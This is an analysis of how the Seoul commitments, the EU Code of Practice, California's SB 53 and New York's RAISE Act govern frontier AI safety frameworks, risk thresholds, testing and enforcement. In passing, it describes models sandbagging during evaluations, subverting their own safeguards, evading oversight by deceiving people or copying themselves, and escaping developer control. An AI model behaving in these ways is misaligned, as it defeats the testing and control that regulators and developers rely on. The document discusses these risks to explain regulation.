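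In California and New York, a large frontier developer must "review and, as appropriate, update" its framework at least once a year. Neither law specifies what the company should look for or requires it to check whether it followed the framework. A review that leads to no changes produces no public record.

If the company makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. This gives the Seoul promise of public reasons a deadline and legal force. But the laws do not define "material", and they do not settle which version applies before the new one is published. A company could change its framework on 1 March, release a model under the new version on 10 March and publish that version on 31 March. The old version probably still applied on 10 March, since it was the published one and the duty to comply refers to the same framework that the company must publish.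 The company would find it hard to hide the change, because the transparency report due on the day of release must summarise the risk assessments it did under its framework.

### What "comply with" changes

The Seoul commitments contain no direct promise to follow the framework. In the text reproduced by AGORA, companies promise to adhere to the commitments, and they set out the processes they "intend to follow" when a model reaches a threshold. Paragraph VIII says outsiders might help assess whether a company adheres to its framework. A company that ignored its own framework would break the spirit of the pledge and might have to answer to journalists or its own employees.

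Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. "Comply with" is the most important legal change from Seoul, because it makes a company's own framework legally binding. New York's law explicitly lists a developer's failure "to comply with its own frontier AI framework" as a violation, alongside failure to publish one. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm Steptoe.

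Suppose a company commits in its framework to run certain tests before every release, then skips them to meet a launch date. The attorney general would have to show only that the company made the commitment and broke it. It would not matter whether the model was dangerous, anyone was harmed or the tests were any good. Such a case would be much easier to bring than one under a general safety standard, where both sides would need experts to argue about what a reasonable developer would have done.

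The duty also varies with what each company has promised. If two companies release models without outside testing, and only one company's framework promises such testing before every release, only that company has broken the law.

The Code has a similar clause in Measure 1.2, under which signatories "will implement the processes and measures outlined in their Framework". The consequences are less direct, because a signatory that ignores its framework has departed only from the Code, and the AI Office would still have to decide whether it had breached Article 55.

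The first public dispute over SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said the model was the first to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". The accusation is not a legal finding, but before 2026 a critic who thought OpenAI had broken its own rules could only have accused it of breaking a promise.

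### No minimum quality in the state laws

The duty to "comply with" a framework holds a company only to the promises it has made. SB 53 requires a company to describe its approach to each of the ten topics but sets no standard for how good that approach must be. A framework with a very high threshold for dangerous capabilities, or with weak mitigations, can be lawful if the company describes it honestly and follows it.

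The statute does set a minimum of sorts for how complete a framework must be. It defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so a short statement of good intentions would probably not qualify. A document that left out one of the ten topics would not comply either, and New York can penalise a company for failing to publish a "compliant document".

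California's legislators chose this design knowingly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to make developers safe and accountable. In one of the law's findings, the legislature says that it intends to create more transparency and that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care", but no section of the law requires due care.

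The RAISE Act was stricter when New York's legislature passed it in 2025. That version would have required large developers to put safeguards in place against unreasonable risks of critical harm, according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025). A court could have found such safeguards too weak even if they matched the company's own safety protocol. When Governor Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it would "impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and the amendment replaced the unreasonable-risk standard with California's list of topics.

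The Code does set a minimum, requiring a signatory's framework to be "state-of-the-art" when the company adopts it and after every update. According to one of the recitals that guide the Code's interpretation, companies will often have to use at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. An unchanged framework can therefore fall below the standard because better methods have appeared elsewhere. Small and medium-sized companies may get simplified ways to comply.

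A minimum of this kind has to be kept up to date. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting said they wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. The Code does not list the methods that count as state of the art, so in a dispute the AI Office would have to argue which ones do.

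### The compliance documents from Anthropic and OpenAI

Two of the leading developers have answered SB 53 with a separate document and kept their older safety policies as voluntary ones.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, two weeks before SB 53 took effect. It was the first major AI company to detail its compliance plans, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. The framework also describes tiers for evaluating model capabilities, the protection of model weights and the response to safety incidents. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy would stay in place as "our voluntary safety policy".

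The compliance document that the law requires of Anthropic is broader than its voluntary policy in two respects. First, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, whereas under SB 53 an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people is enough. Second, the compliance document covers more risks, including radiological risks, nuclear risks and cyber operations. Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy, released in February 2026, dropped the first two and its references to the third, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI.

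But Anthropic made its newer and more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy. They include detailed Risk Reports on its models, a roadmap of safety goals, and outside review of the reports in some cases. Because Anthropic has designated the other document as its SB 53 framework, these promises probably fall outside the "comply with" clause.

Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptable, and four more versions followed by July 2026. SB 53's rule on changes, with its 30-day deadline, probably did not apply to any of them either. Anthropic did publish its reasons for version 3.0, as the Seoul commitments require, but it had no clear duty to do so under California law. In the December announcement, it had praised the law for ensuring that safety commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". That is true of commitments in the compliance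 framework, but the company can change even those as long as it explains why.

OpenAI published its own compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, on 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect. The document "is designed to meet the baseline legal requirements" of frontier AI laws. It serves as the company's framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the Code. It does not mention the RAISE Act, which did not yet apply. OpenAI (2026) described its Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

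The document contains some firm promises and some that OpenAI could hardly break. The table below gives examples. The last column is written as if California's attorney general were trying to enforce each promise under the "comply with" clause.

| Subject | Wording or content | Room for enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests before release | Models in scope "undergo a suite of scalable evaluations" | Clear: a release with no evaluations would break the promise |
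| Release decision | OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, unless further mitigations reduce it enough | Partial: OpenAI judges what is acceptable |
| Deciding whether a model has reached a threshold | "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" | Very little |
| Outside experts | "We may solicit and obtain input" | None: asking nobody would be consistent with it |
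| Lighter tests between full assessments | "we may from time to time conduct" them | None |
| Changes to the document | Publication of material updates and their justification within 30 days | Clear, and SB 53 already requires it |

The clause is most useful when a company has made a promise about release decisions. Neither state law requires a company to hold back a dangerous model, but OpenAI's own framework does, so in California a release that plainly contradicted OpenAI's risk assessment could be unlawful.

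Other passages are narrower than the law they respond to. SB 53 requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, such as models circumventing oversight. OpenAI's processes apply to internal models only "in some cases", and only for the risk of circumventing oversight. The document also refers to incidents with more than 50 fatalities, whereas the statute counts serious injuries too. OpenAI does adopt the statutory definition elsewhere. OpenAI's plan to remedy any failure to follow the framework applies only to the Code, since the state laws require no such plan.

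The published document is a summary, so its wording on lighter tests does not show that OpenAI is ignoring the Code, under which signatories "will" run such tests. The full framework that goes to the AI Office may be firmer, and it may include the forecasts of when models will reach higher tiers that the public version omits.

An attorney general might still try to enforce the voluntary policies. SB 53 defines a framework by what it does, whatever the company calls it, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could meet that definition. OpenAI's compliance document also refers readers to it for more detail on deployment decisions. The companies could reply, with good reason, that the law requires them to publish and follow "a" framework and that they have chosen which one. The attorney general could more safely rely on the ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages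 catastrophic risk, which applies wherever the company makes the statement. But a company can defend a statement that it made in good faith and that was reasonable at the time, and this defense would often cover a promise that the company sincerely made and later dropped.

### Do enforceable frameworks reward vague ones?

The argument that they do starts with the advice a company's lawyers would give. A precise promise carries a risk of penalties that a vague one avoids, and the law does not reward precision. A careful lawyer would therefore replace "will" with "may" wherever possible and move anything ambitious to another document. OpenAI's text often uses such wording, and both companies have kept a voluntary policy separate from the legal one.

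A similar incentive arose without any legal penalty. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a capability threshold, because reaching one would have triggered very costly mitigations or even a pause. Legal penalties strengthen this incentive, and the state laws leave the company to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

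Defenders of company-written standards argue that the alternative is also vague. Hochul complained that the original RAISE Act lacked specificity, and a company learns less about what it must do on a given day from a duty to prevent "unreasonable risk" than from its own framework. Defenders also argue that the science changes too fast for fixed rules. Anthropic writes in its 2026 policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and a legislature would have even more trouble doing so.

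The state laws also give developers some incentive to write a substantive framework. For each new model, a large developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of third-party involvement and the other steps it took under the framework. A company with an empty framework would have little to report, and readers could compare its reports with its competitors'. This incentive depends on readers who care, and the company writes the summaries itself.

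Williams and Freund argue that a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it would not follow in practice. They were writing about Anthropic's voluntary policy, but the argument applies more strongly to a policy required by law. If the "comply with" clause leads companies to delete promises they never meant to keep, the public loses little protection and learns what the companies will actually do. Williams and Freund also worried that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

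The incentive to be vague seems real, but there is little evidence that it has changed what companies do. OpenAI's document had no predecessor under the law, so nobody can show that SB 53 led the company to soften a firmer draft. The clearest effect so far is on where companies put their promises, though both companies have also given other reasons for keeping separate documents. OpenAI pointed out that its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on legal compute thresholds, and Anthropic wanted to keep its policy focused on the risks it considers most important.

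The Code's minimum standard deals with part of the problem, since a signatory cannot meet it merely by following a weak framework, but companies keep some discretion. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (2026) argues that the Code identifies the steps at which companies must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant and how much to justify. Even where the Code requires a justification, as it does for the criteria for acceptable risk, companies have room to decide what counts as an adequate one.

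One of her examples comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Astra sometimes refuses dangerous requests, and a refusal during a capability test may mean either that the model can't do the task or that it won't. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which treats the model as capable. Martino Lena calls this cautious choice defensible, but she objects that it is a value judgment that looks like a technical method, and that OpenAI has no duty to identify it as a judgment.

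She proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the steps in a model's life at which companies have to make such judgments, and that each company explain its decision at each step. Companies could still decide as they like, but the AI Office could compare their answers and challenge the outliers. This modest change would help with vague frameworks because a company could no longer choose which of its judgments to mention.

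Anthropic's policy goes further in principle. Anthropic concedes that flexible standards create a problem because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It suggests that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether that case is adequate. Neither state law gives anyone the authority to make these decisions.

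## Risk thresholds

The most important choice that these rules leave to companies is where to set the thresholds in their frameworks. The word "threshold" can be confusing, because people who write about frontier AI law use it for three different things:

- a coverage threshold, which decides whether a rule applies to a model or a company at all, such as the 10^26 operations in the state laws
- a harm threshold, which is the amount of damage an event must do before it counts for the purposes of the law, such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people
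- a risk threshold, which is the level at which a model is too dangerous to develop or release as it stands

Paragraph II of the Seoul commitments is about risk thresholds. The state laws set exact figures for coverage and harm, including the figure of 50 people, but they do not limit how dangerous a model may be. Under either law, a company can release a model that poses a catastrophic risk, as the statute defines it, if the company follows its own framework and makes the required disclosures.

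| | Coverage | Harm | Unacceptable risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments | Models that match or exceed the most advanced ones | "Severe risks", with no definition | Each company sets thresholds for intolerable risk |
| AI Act and the Code | Presumption above 10^25 operations | Systemic risk, with no figure | Each company sets tiers and criteria, and justifies them |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people or more than $1 billion | No line |
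| Original RAISE Act | More than 10^26 operations, plus cost tests | Critical harm: at least 100 people or $1 billion | "Unreasonable risk of critical harm" |

The EU's coverage threshold is 10^25 training operations, but according to METR (2026), the AI Office can exempt a model above it or decide that a model below it is covered. The California and New York definitions leave no such discretion, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is outside both laws however capable it is.

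### The Seoul version

Paragraph II, as AGORA reproduces it, sets five conditions for a company's thresholds. It should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. The company should define the thresholds with input from trusted actors, including its home government "as appropriate", explain how it chose them, and give specific examples of intolerable situations. The thresholds should also align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party.

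A note at the end of the commitments lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the deployment context or other relevant factors. Companies can therefore make very different promises. For biological weapons, a company could set a capability threshold, such as whether a model can guide someone with basic laboratory training through making a known pathogen. It could also set a risk threshold, such as whether the model adds more than one in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The risk threshold is closer to what the public cares about, but the added chance of an attack is very hard to estimate, while the company can at least partly test for the capability.

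The choice also affects whether the Seoul paragraphs are consistent with each other. Paragraphs III and IV refer to mitigations that keep risk below the thresholds. This works for risk thresholds, since a filter that blocks dangerous requests makes an attack less likely. It suits capability thresholds less well, because a model behind a filter still has the capability, and only removing the knowledge from the model would bring it back below the threshold. A company with capability thresholds therefore has to write the safeguards into the threshold or judge the remaining risk separately.

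Companies mostly based their thresholds on capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) notes that every policy in the original August 2024 study used capability thresholds. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published policies, all of them Seoul signatories. On that count, eight of the twenty signatories had no published thresholds ten months after the Paris deadline, including IBM, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai. IBM and Mistral have signed the Code, so if either has a model with systemic risk, the AI Office should receive its thresholds even if the public doesn't.

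### Which risks count in the EU

A company that follows the Code must first identify which risks need a threshold. The AI Act defines a systemic risk in Article 3(65), and Appendix 1 of the European Commission's Code breaks the definition into three essential characteristics. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of its effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. That impact must be able to spread at scale through products and services that other companies build on the model.

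None of these is quantified. The Code adds characteristics that contribute to a risk being systemic, such as harm that could spread faster than anyone could respond, that would be hard to reverse, or that a handful of people could cause.

Four risks are always on the list, whatever the company thinks of them:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for malicious actors to obtain or use such weapons.
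- Loss of control: humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

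The company must then look for other systemic risks. The Code lists many examples, including major accidents, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy and non-human welfare. The company must also consider information from the AI Office, the Act's Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, and bodies that the AI Office endorses for this purpose. Most of the listed examples probably won't qualify as systemic risks for most models, because weaker models pose the same risks or because the impact is too small, but the company must still go through this process and describe it to the AI Office.

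### How the Code's tiers work

Measure 4.1 then requires the company to do four things:

1. Define systemic risk tiers for each risk. The company must define them in terms of capabilities, though it can add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For a risk outside the four above, the company can use other criteria if tiers don't suit it.
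2. Describe how it will use the tiers to decide whether each risk is acceptable, and whether all the risks together are.
3. Justify how using the tiers in this way ensures that the risks are acceptable.
4. Apply the criteria to the model, with a safety margin.

Suppose a company tests its models for cyber offence on 100 simulated attacks and sets Tier 1 at 20 successful attacks, Tier 2 at 50 and Tier 3 at 80. Its new model succeeds at 44. The model has reached Tier 1 but not Tier 2 or Tier 3, so the tiers satisfy the Code. Based on the raw score, the company needs only the mitigations that its framework lists for Tier 1.

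The safety margin can change that. It must take into account three kinds of uncertainty:

- The risk may grow after the assessment. Better tools, for example, could let the same model succeed at more attacks a few months after release.
- The assessment may be wrong. The testers may have failed to draw out everything the model can do, or the company's earlier assessments may have turned out too low.
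- The mitigations may fail. Users may find a way around them or switch them off, and a model might subvert them itself. If a filter stopped 98 of 100 attempts at misuse in testing, the company might assume that it will stop only 90 in practice.

If the company sets a margin of ten attacks, it treats any score of 40 or more as Tier 2, and the new model needs the stronger mitigations. With a margin of five, the line is 45 and the model stays in Tier 1 by a single attack. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" for the risk but does not specify a size or a method for calculating one. A company that wants to release quickly has a reason to prefer the smaller margin, but would have to defend it to the AI Office.

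Cautious scoring can provide some of the same protection. OpenAI counted GPT-6 Astra's refusals as successes in capability tests, which guarded against underestimating the model's capabilities but not against later improvements or failed safeguards.

Without the rule about an unreached tier, a model could pass every tier and leave the company's framework with no warning of what comes next. As models improve, the company therefore has to keep adding tiers at the top. The Code's forecasts estimate when a model will reach the next tier. If the company's previous model succeeded at 30 attacks six months earlier, the new one has gained 14, and another six would take it to Tier 2. At a steady pace, that is less than three months away. A real forecast would be more complicated, and the company must make its best efforts to collect relevant information from models already on the market.

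### Where unacceptable risk begins

Under the Code, a model can reach a tier that calls for strong mitigations and still pose an acceptable risk if those mitigations are good enough. The Code's counterpart to Seoul's "intolerable" risk is therefore a risk that the company judges unacceptable after considering the tiers, the mitigations and the safety margin together.

The company has a lot of freedom in that judgment. It must estimate the probability and severity of harm, but the Code allows estimates in words, such as "unlikely" and "high", as well as numbers. The company must also judge the risks together, since a model could fall just below the threshold for each of the four and still be dangerous overall, but the Code does not explain how to combine them.

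The main check is that the company must justify in detail, in its report to the AI Office on each model, why it accepts the risks. The report must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Those conditions are useful to a regulator because the company states them in advance. If a company wrote that its conclusion depended on nobody finding a general way around its filters, and someone then found one, the AI Office could hold the company to its own reasoning.

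It's less clear how strictly the AI Office will read "measurable". OpenAI's public framework, which also serves as its summary under the Code, describes deciding whether a model has reached a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. OpenAI could argue that each test gives a measurement and that someone still has to weigh the results. The AI Office could answer that a tier is not measurable if two careful people could disagree, given the same results, about whether the model had reached it. The Seoul condition that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold is ambiguous in the same way.

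Well-formed tiers also do not guarantee that the risk is low. METR (2025) provides a template framework that follows the Code and has a section on risk tiers, but does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could fill in every part of such a document and still set its tiers too high.

The Code is stricter than the Seoul Commitments on most points. A company must justify its thresholds rather than merely explain them, add a safety margin, and define at least one risk tier that its model has not reached. The Code is weaker on the Seoul request for specific examples of intolerable situations. Its nearest counterpart is a duty to develop scenarios for each risk, but these describe how harm might come about, and a company need not say when the situation would become intolerable.

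### Thresholds without a line in the state laws

California's SB 53 (2025) requires large frontier developers to describe how they approach defining and assessing the thresholds they use to identify whether a model has capabilities that "could pose a catastrophic risk". These thresholds may have several tiers.

The phrase "could pose" marks the point at which a company should become concerned. The framework must also describe how the company then applies mitigations and how it reviews them when deciding whether to deploy the model, but it does not have to describe how much risk may remain afterwards. The company in the example above could cover the topic by publishing its 50-attack threshold and listing the safeguards it adds at that point, without saying what risk it was willing to accept.

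SB 53 also does not require the thresholds to be measurable, or require the company to justify them, allow for error or forecast when a model will reach the next one. New York's wording on thresholds is the same, except that the framework as a whole must be more detailed. According to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), which compares the two statutes, DIGIT has broad power to make rules, including on additional reporting or publication. It could perhaps use that power to ask companies for the reasons for their thresholds. Its power to require a company to draw a line between acceptable and unacceptable risk is more doubtful, since the statute contains no such line for a rule to implement.

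The original RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), took the opposite approach. It set a legal threshold, "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and did not require developers to set their own. A developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail how it would test whether a model posed such a risk. The amendment replaced the legal threshold with a requirement that developers describe their own thresholds, so neither version contains both.

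Legislators had some reason not to set a numerical limit on risk. They would have had to decide how large a chance of how many deaths the public should bear, and then rely on estimates that companies can't yet make with much confidence. A phrase like "unreasonable risk" avoids the number but is vague, which Governor Hochul objected to. The amended act doesn't remove the need to decide how much risk is acceptable every time a company releases a powerful model. Under the state laws, the company decides, and it need not publish the standard it used.

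### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk has several parts, and all of them have to be present. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to the harm. The harm must reach more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property losses above $1 billion. It must arise from a single incident. And in that incident the model must do one of three things:

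- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, such as a textbook. It also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The New York State Senate's text of the amended RAISE Act has the same definition and specifies that a fall in the value of shares is not damage to property.

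The original RAISE Act used the term "critical harm" and set a higher bar for casualties than SB 53. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. It did not have to come from a single incident.

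Suppose a frontier model, acting without supervision, attacks a chemical plant's control system, killing 70 people and causing $400 million in damage. A foreseeable and material risk of this event is a catastrophic risk under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act because the deaths exceed 50. The damage is under $1 billion, but meeting either test is enough. The event fails both tests under the original RAISE Act. The Code sets no figure. The company would ask whether the risk belongs under cyber offence or loss of control, and whether its criteria make that risk acceptable.

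The table gives this case and a few variations.

| Event | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | Original RAISE Act | The Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupervised attack on the plant: 70 deaths, $400 million in damage | Counts | Does not count | Cyber offence, perhaps loss of control |
| The same attack, with 30 serious injuries as well | Counts | Counts, at exactly 100 people | Same |
| A hacker directs the model throughout an attack that kills 120 people | Probably does not count: a human is in charge | Probably does not count, for the same reason | Cyber offence |
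| 600 unrelated, unsupervised thefts of $2 million each | Probably does not count: no single incident is large enough | Arguably counts: $1.2 billion in total | Perhaps loss of control |
| A manipulation campaign swings an election, with no deaths or property damage | Does not count | Does not count | Harmful manipulation |

The most surprising gap in the state laws is their limited coverage of hackers who use models to attack targets such as hospitals, which is among the first risks people worry about. The laws cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or evades its developer's or user's control. The Code covers the risk directly because its definition of cyber offence includes making sophisticated attacks much easier for malicious actors.

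METR's comparison of the two lists also shows that only the Code includes harmful manipulation, while only SB 53 lists autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft as separate items. A company that wants a single framework for Europe and the United States has to use the broader definition for each risk.

The state laws contain no probability figures. Their definition of catastrophic risk specifies how much harm an event must cause, but describes its likelihood only with the words "foreseeable and material". One model might have a one in 100 chance of causing the plant disaster in a given year, and another a one in a million chance. Either disaster would kill 70 people, and the company has to decide for itself which of these chances is material. A harm threshold helps a company identify which disasters to consider, but it doesn't set the probability at which the risk becomes too high.

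### Government input and the plan for shared thresholds

Two of Seoul's five conditions, input from home governments and alignment with international agreements, were meant to stop companies from setting thresholds entirely on their own. Neither condition remains in its original form.

The Code mentions governments in a nearby clause, which requires a company to describe whether outside input influences its decisions to go ahead with a model, but it does not require input on where the tiers should be. The AI Office sees the tiers only after the company has confirmed its framework. It can then object to them, but only as a supervisor, and the company's home government has no role. In California and New York, a company can publish its thresholds without consulting anyone.

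As for international alignment, it was never clear what companies were supposed to align with. The day after the companies signed, ministers at Seoul named treaties such as the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which deal with the conduct of states. A company could respect these treaties by treating serious help with biological weapons as intolerable, but they give no guidance on how much help is serious.

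The EU Code itself takes international approaches into account in its choice of the four specified risks. That choice determines which risks a company must consider, but not the level at which they become unacceptable. SB 53 instead requires a company to describe how it incorporates national and international standards into its framework. California's Department of Technology must also consider thresholds in international standards when it reviews the law each year, but it reviews the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and is not required to review the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. By contrast, New York's office can recommend changes to any part of the RAISE Act in its yearly report, due from January 2028.

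In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative said they planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They hoped to develop proposals before the Paris summit. China took part in the Seoul summit but did not sign the statement, so the plan did not include the home government of Zhipu.ai, one of the companies that had promised to take its government's input.

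The ministers gave some content to "severe" by recognising two capabilities that could pose such a risk. The first was a model's ability to meaningfully help non-state actors develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The second was its ability to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. Both now appear in some form in the Code and the state laws, which also cover radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. The later drafters didn't necessarily use the ministers' list, since companies were already testing for much the same things.

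The UK government's press release *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit* described this as countries agreeing to develop "shared risk thresholds". That is firmer than the statement itself, in which ministers wrote of a plan and an "ambition". In the press release, Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would establish thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, and countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe".

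The state laws fit Donelan's division of responsibilities oddly. SB 53 has companies set the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, which is close to the job she gave to governments. The statute does not include the job she gave to companies, which was to set a level of risk beyond which they would not release a model.

A shared threshold would have let the public compare models from different companies. When OpenAI announces that a model has reached its "high" category for cybersecurity, the public does not learn whether a competitor's model would have reached the same point, because the competitor has a different scale and different tests. If governments had agreed on a single description of a severe cyber capability and a way to test for it, companies could still have chosen different safeguards, but outsiders could have seen which models needed them.

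The threshold clauses in the Code, SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act do not refer to a level that governments have agreed on, but such a level could still enter through existing provisions. The AI Office could include it in guidance, and signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in line with that guidance. In California and New York, companies would have to address an international standard containing the threshold in their frameworks, though a company could comply by explaining that it had adopted only part of the standard.

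## Assessing and reducing risk

A threshold is useful only if a company tests its models against it and can act when a model gets too close. Paragraph I of the Seoul commitments covers assessing risks across a model's life, paragraph III covers mitigations and paragraph V covers continued investment. Under paragraph I in AGORA's copy of the commitments, companies should consider a model's capabilities, the context in which they develop and deploy it, and how well their mitigations work against foreseeable misuse. They should also consider outside evaluations, including those by independent evaluators and home governments, but only "as appropriate". In paragraph III, they promise only to "articulate" how they will choose and apply mitigations, such as changing the system's behaviour or securing unreleased weights.

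None of these paragraphs specifies how good a test or a mitigation has to be. The Code does so for most tests and mitigations. The state laws mostly don't, but they require companies to report on their use of their own models, which the Code does not.

### The order of work under the Code

Measure 1.2 of the European Commission's Code sets up two levels of assessment. Throughout a model's life, the company runs light tests, which it can automate, at trigger points it chooses. These can be a date, a stage of development, an amount of training compute or a new group of users getting access. For example, a company planning a training run of 10^26 operations could test the model after every 10^25. Depending on the results, the company must investigate further or move to a full assessment.

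The full assessment must happen at least once before the company puts the model on the market. The company has to:

1. identify the systemic risks, including the four that the Code specifies
2. write scenarios in which each risk could come about
3. gather information that doesn't depend on the model, from sources such as research literature, incident records and expert interviews
4. evaluate the model
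5. model each risk, by tracing the steps that lead from the model to the harm
6. estimate how probable and how severe the harm is
7. decide whether the risks are acceptable, using its systemic risk tiers and any other criteria
8. if they aren't, apply mitigations and go back to the first step

A company assessing the risk of cyber offence might consider a scenario in which criminal gangs use its model to break into hospital networks and hold patient data to ransom. It estimates that 50 gangs a year try this and that 2% succeed without the model, or one a year. Its evaluations suggest that 6%, or three a year, would succeed with the model's help. If each successful attack does €40 million of damage, the model adds €80 million a year in expected damage. The company decides that this is unacceptable and adds a filter that blocks most of the relevant requests. New tests suggest that 3% of gangs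 would now succeed, which reduces the added damage to €20 million a year. The company then has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

The difficult step is converting a test score into the 6% figure. A company can measure how many simulated attacks a model completes, but how much that ability would help a real gang depends on the gang, the hospital and the police. The Code doesn't specify a method for this step.

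The company must repeat the full assessment when it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Grounds include access to new tools, a serious incident involving a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. For its most capable models the company must repeat the assessment at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, the company will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model qualifies for an exemption for low-risk models. It doesn't need to redo the parts that are still valid. If the company changes a model in a way that undermines its case, it must do the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

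The company has to monitor the model after release to notice such grounds. The Code's suggested methods include user feedback, rewards for people who report flaws, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse. A company that builds its own products on the model must also monitor the model in those products.

### Standards for the tests

Many of the Code's measures require methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice to the forefront of research. Best practice is whatever developers of these models accept as the best method at the time, so a company that copied the best test any competitor used could still fall short. Because the standard rises as methods improve, it partly serves the same purpose as Seoul's promise of continued investment.

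The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Seoul text leaves "as appropriate" undefined, so a company can read it as permission to do less. A company that did less under the Code would have to argue that its choice was good enough for that purpose.

Appendix 3 of the Code requires evaluation results to be accurate, to carry over to conditions outside the test, and to be reproducible by others. Testers should have relevant expertise, such as a doctorate or three years' work in the field, and enough time, computing power and access. The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most risks and methods.

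The requirement most likely to change a test result is on elicitation, which means drawing out everything a model can do. Testers must draw out at least as much as a misuser in the company's scenario could, and must guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. In the earlier example, a model succeeded at 44 of 100 simulated cyberattacks, below the 50 at which the company's Tier 2 began. Suppose the testers had used the model without modifying it, while a real gang would connect it to hacking tools and retrain it to stop refusing. If the model succeeds at 56 attacks with that preparation, it belongs in Tier 2.

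### When outsiders must test a model

At Seoul, companies promised to consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, they must arrange such evaluations for each systemic risk before release, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing one or the company tried and failed to find a qualified evaluator.

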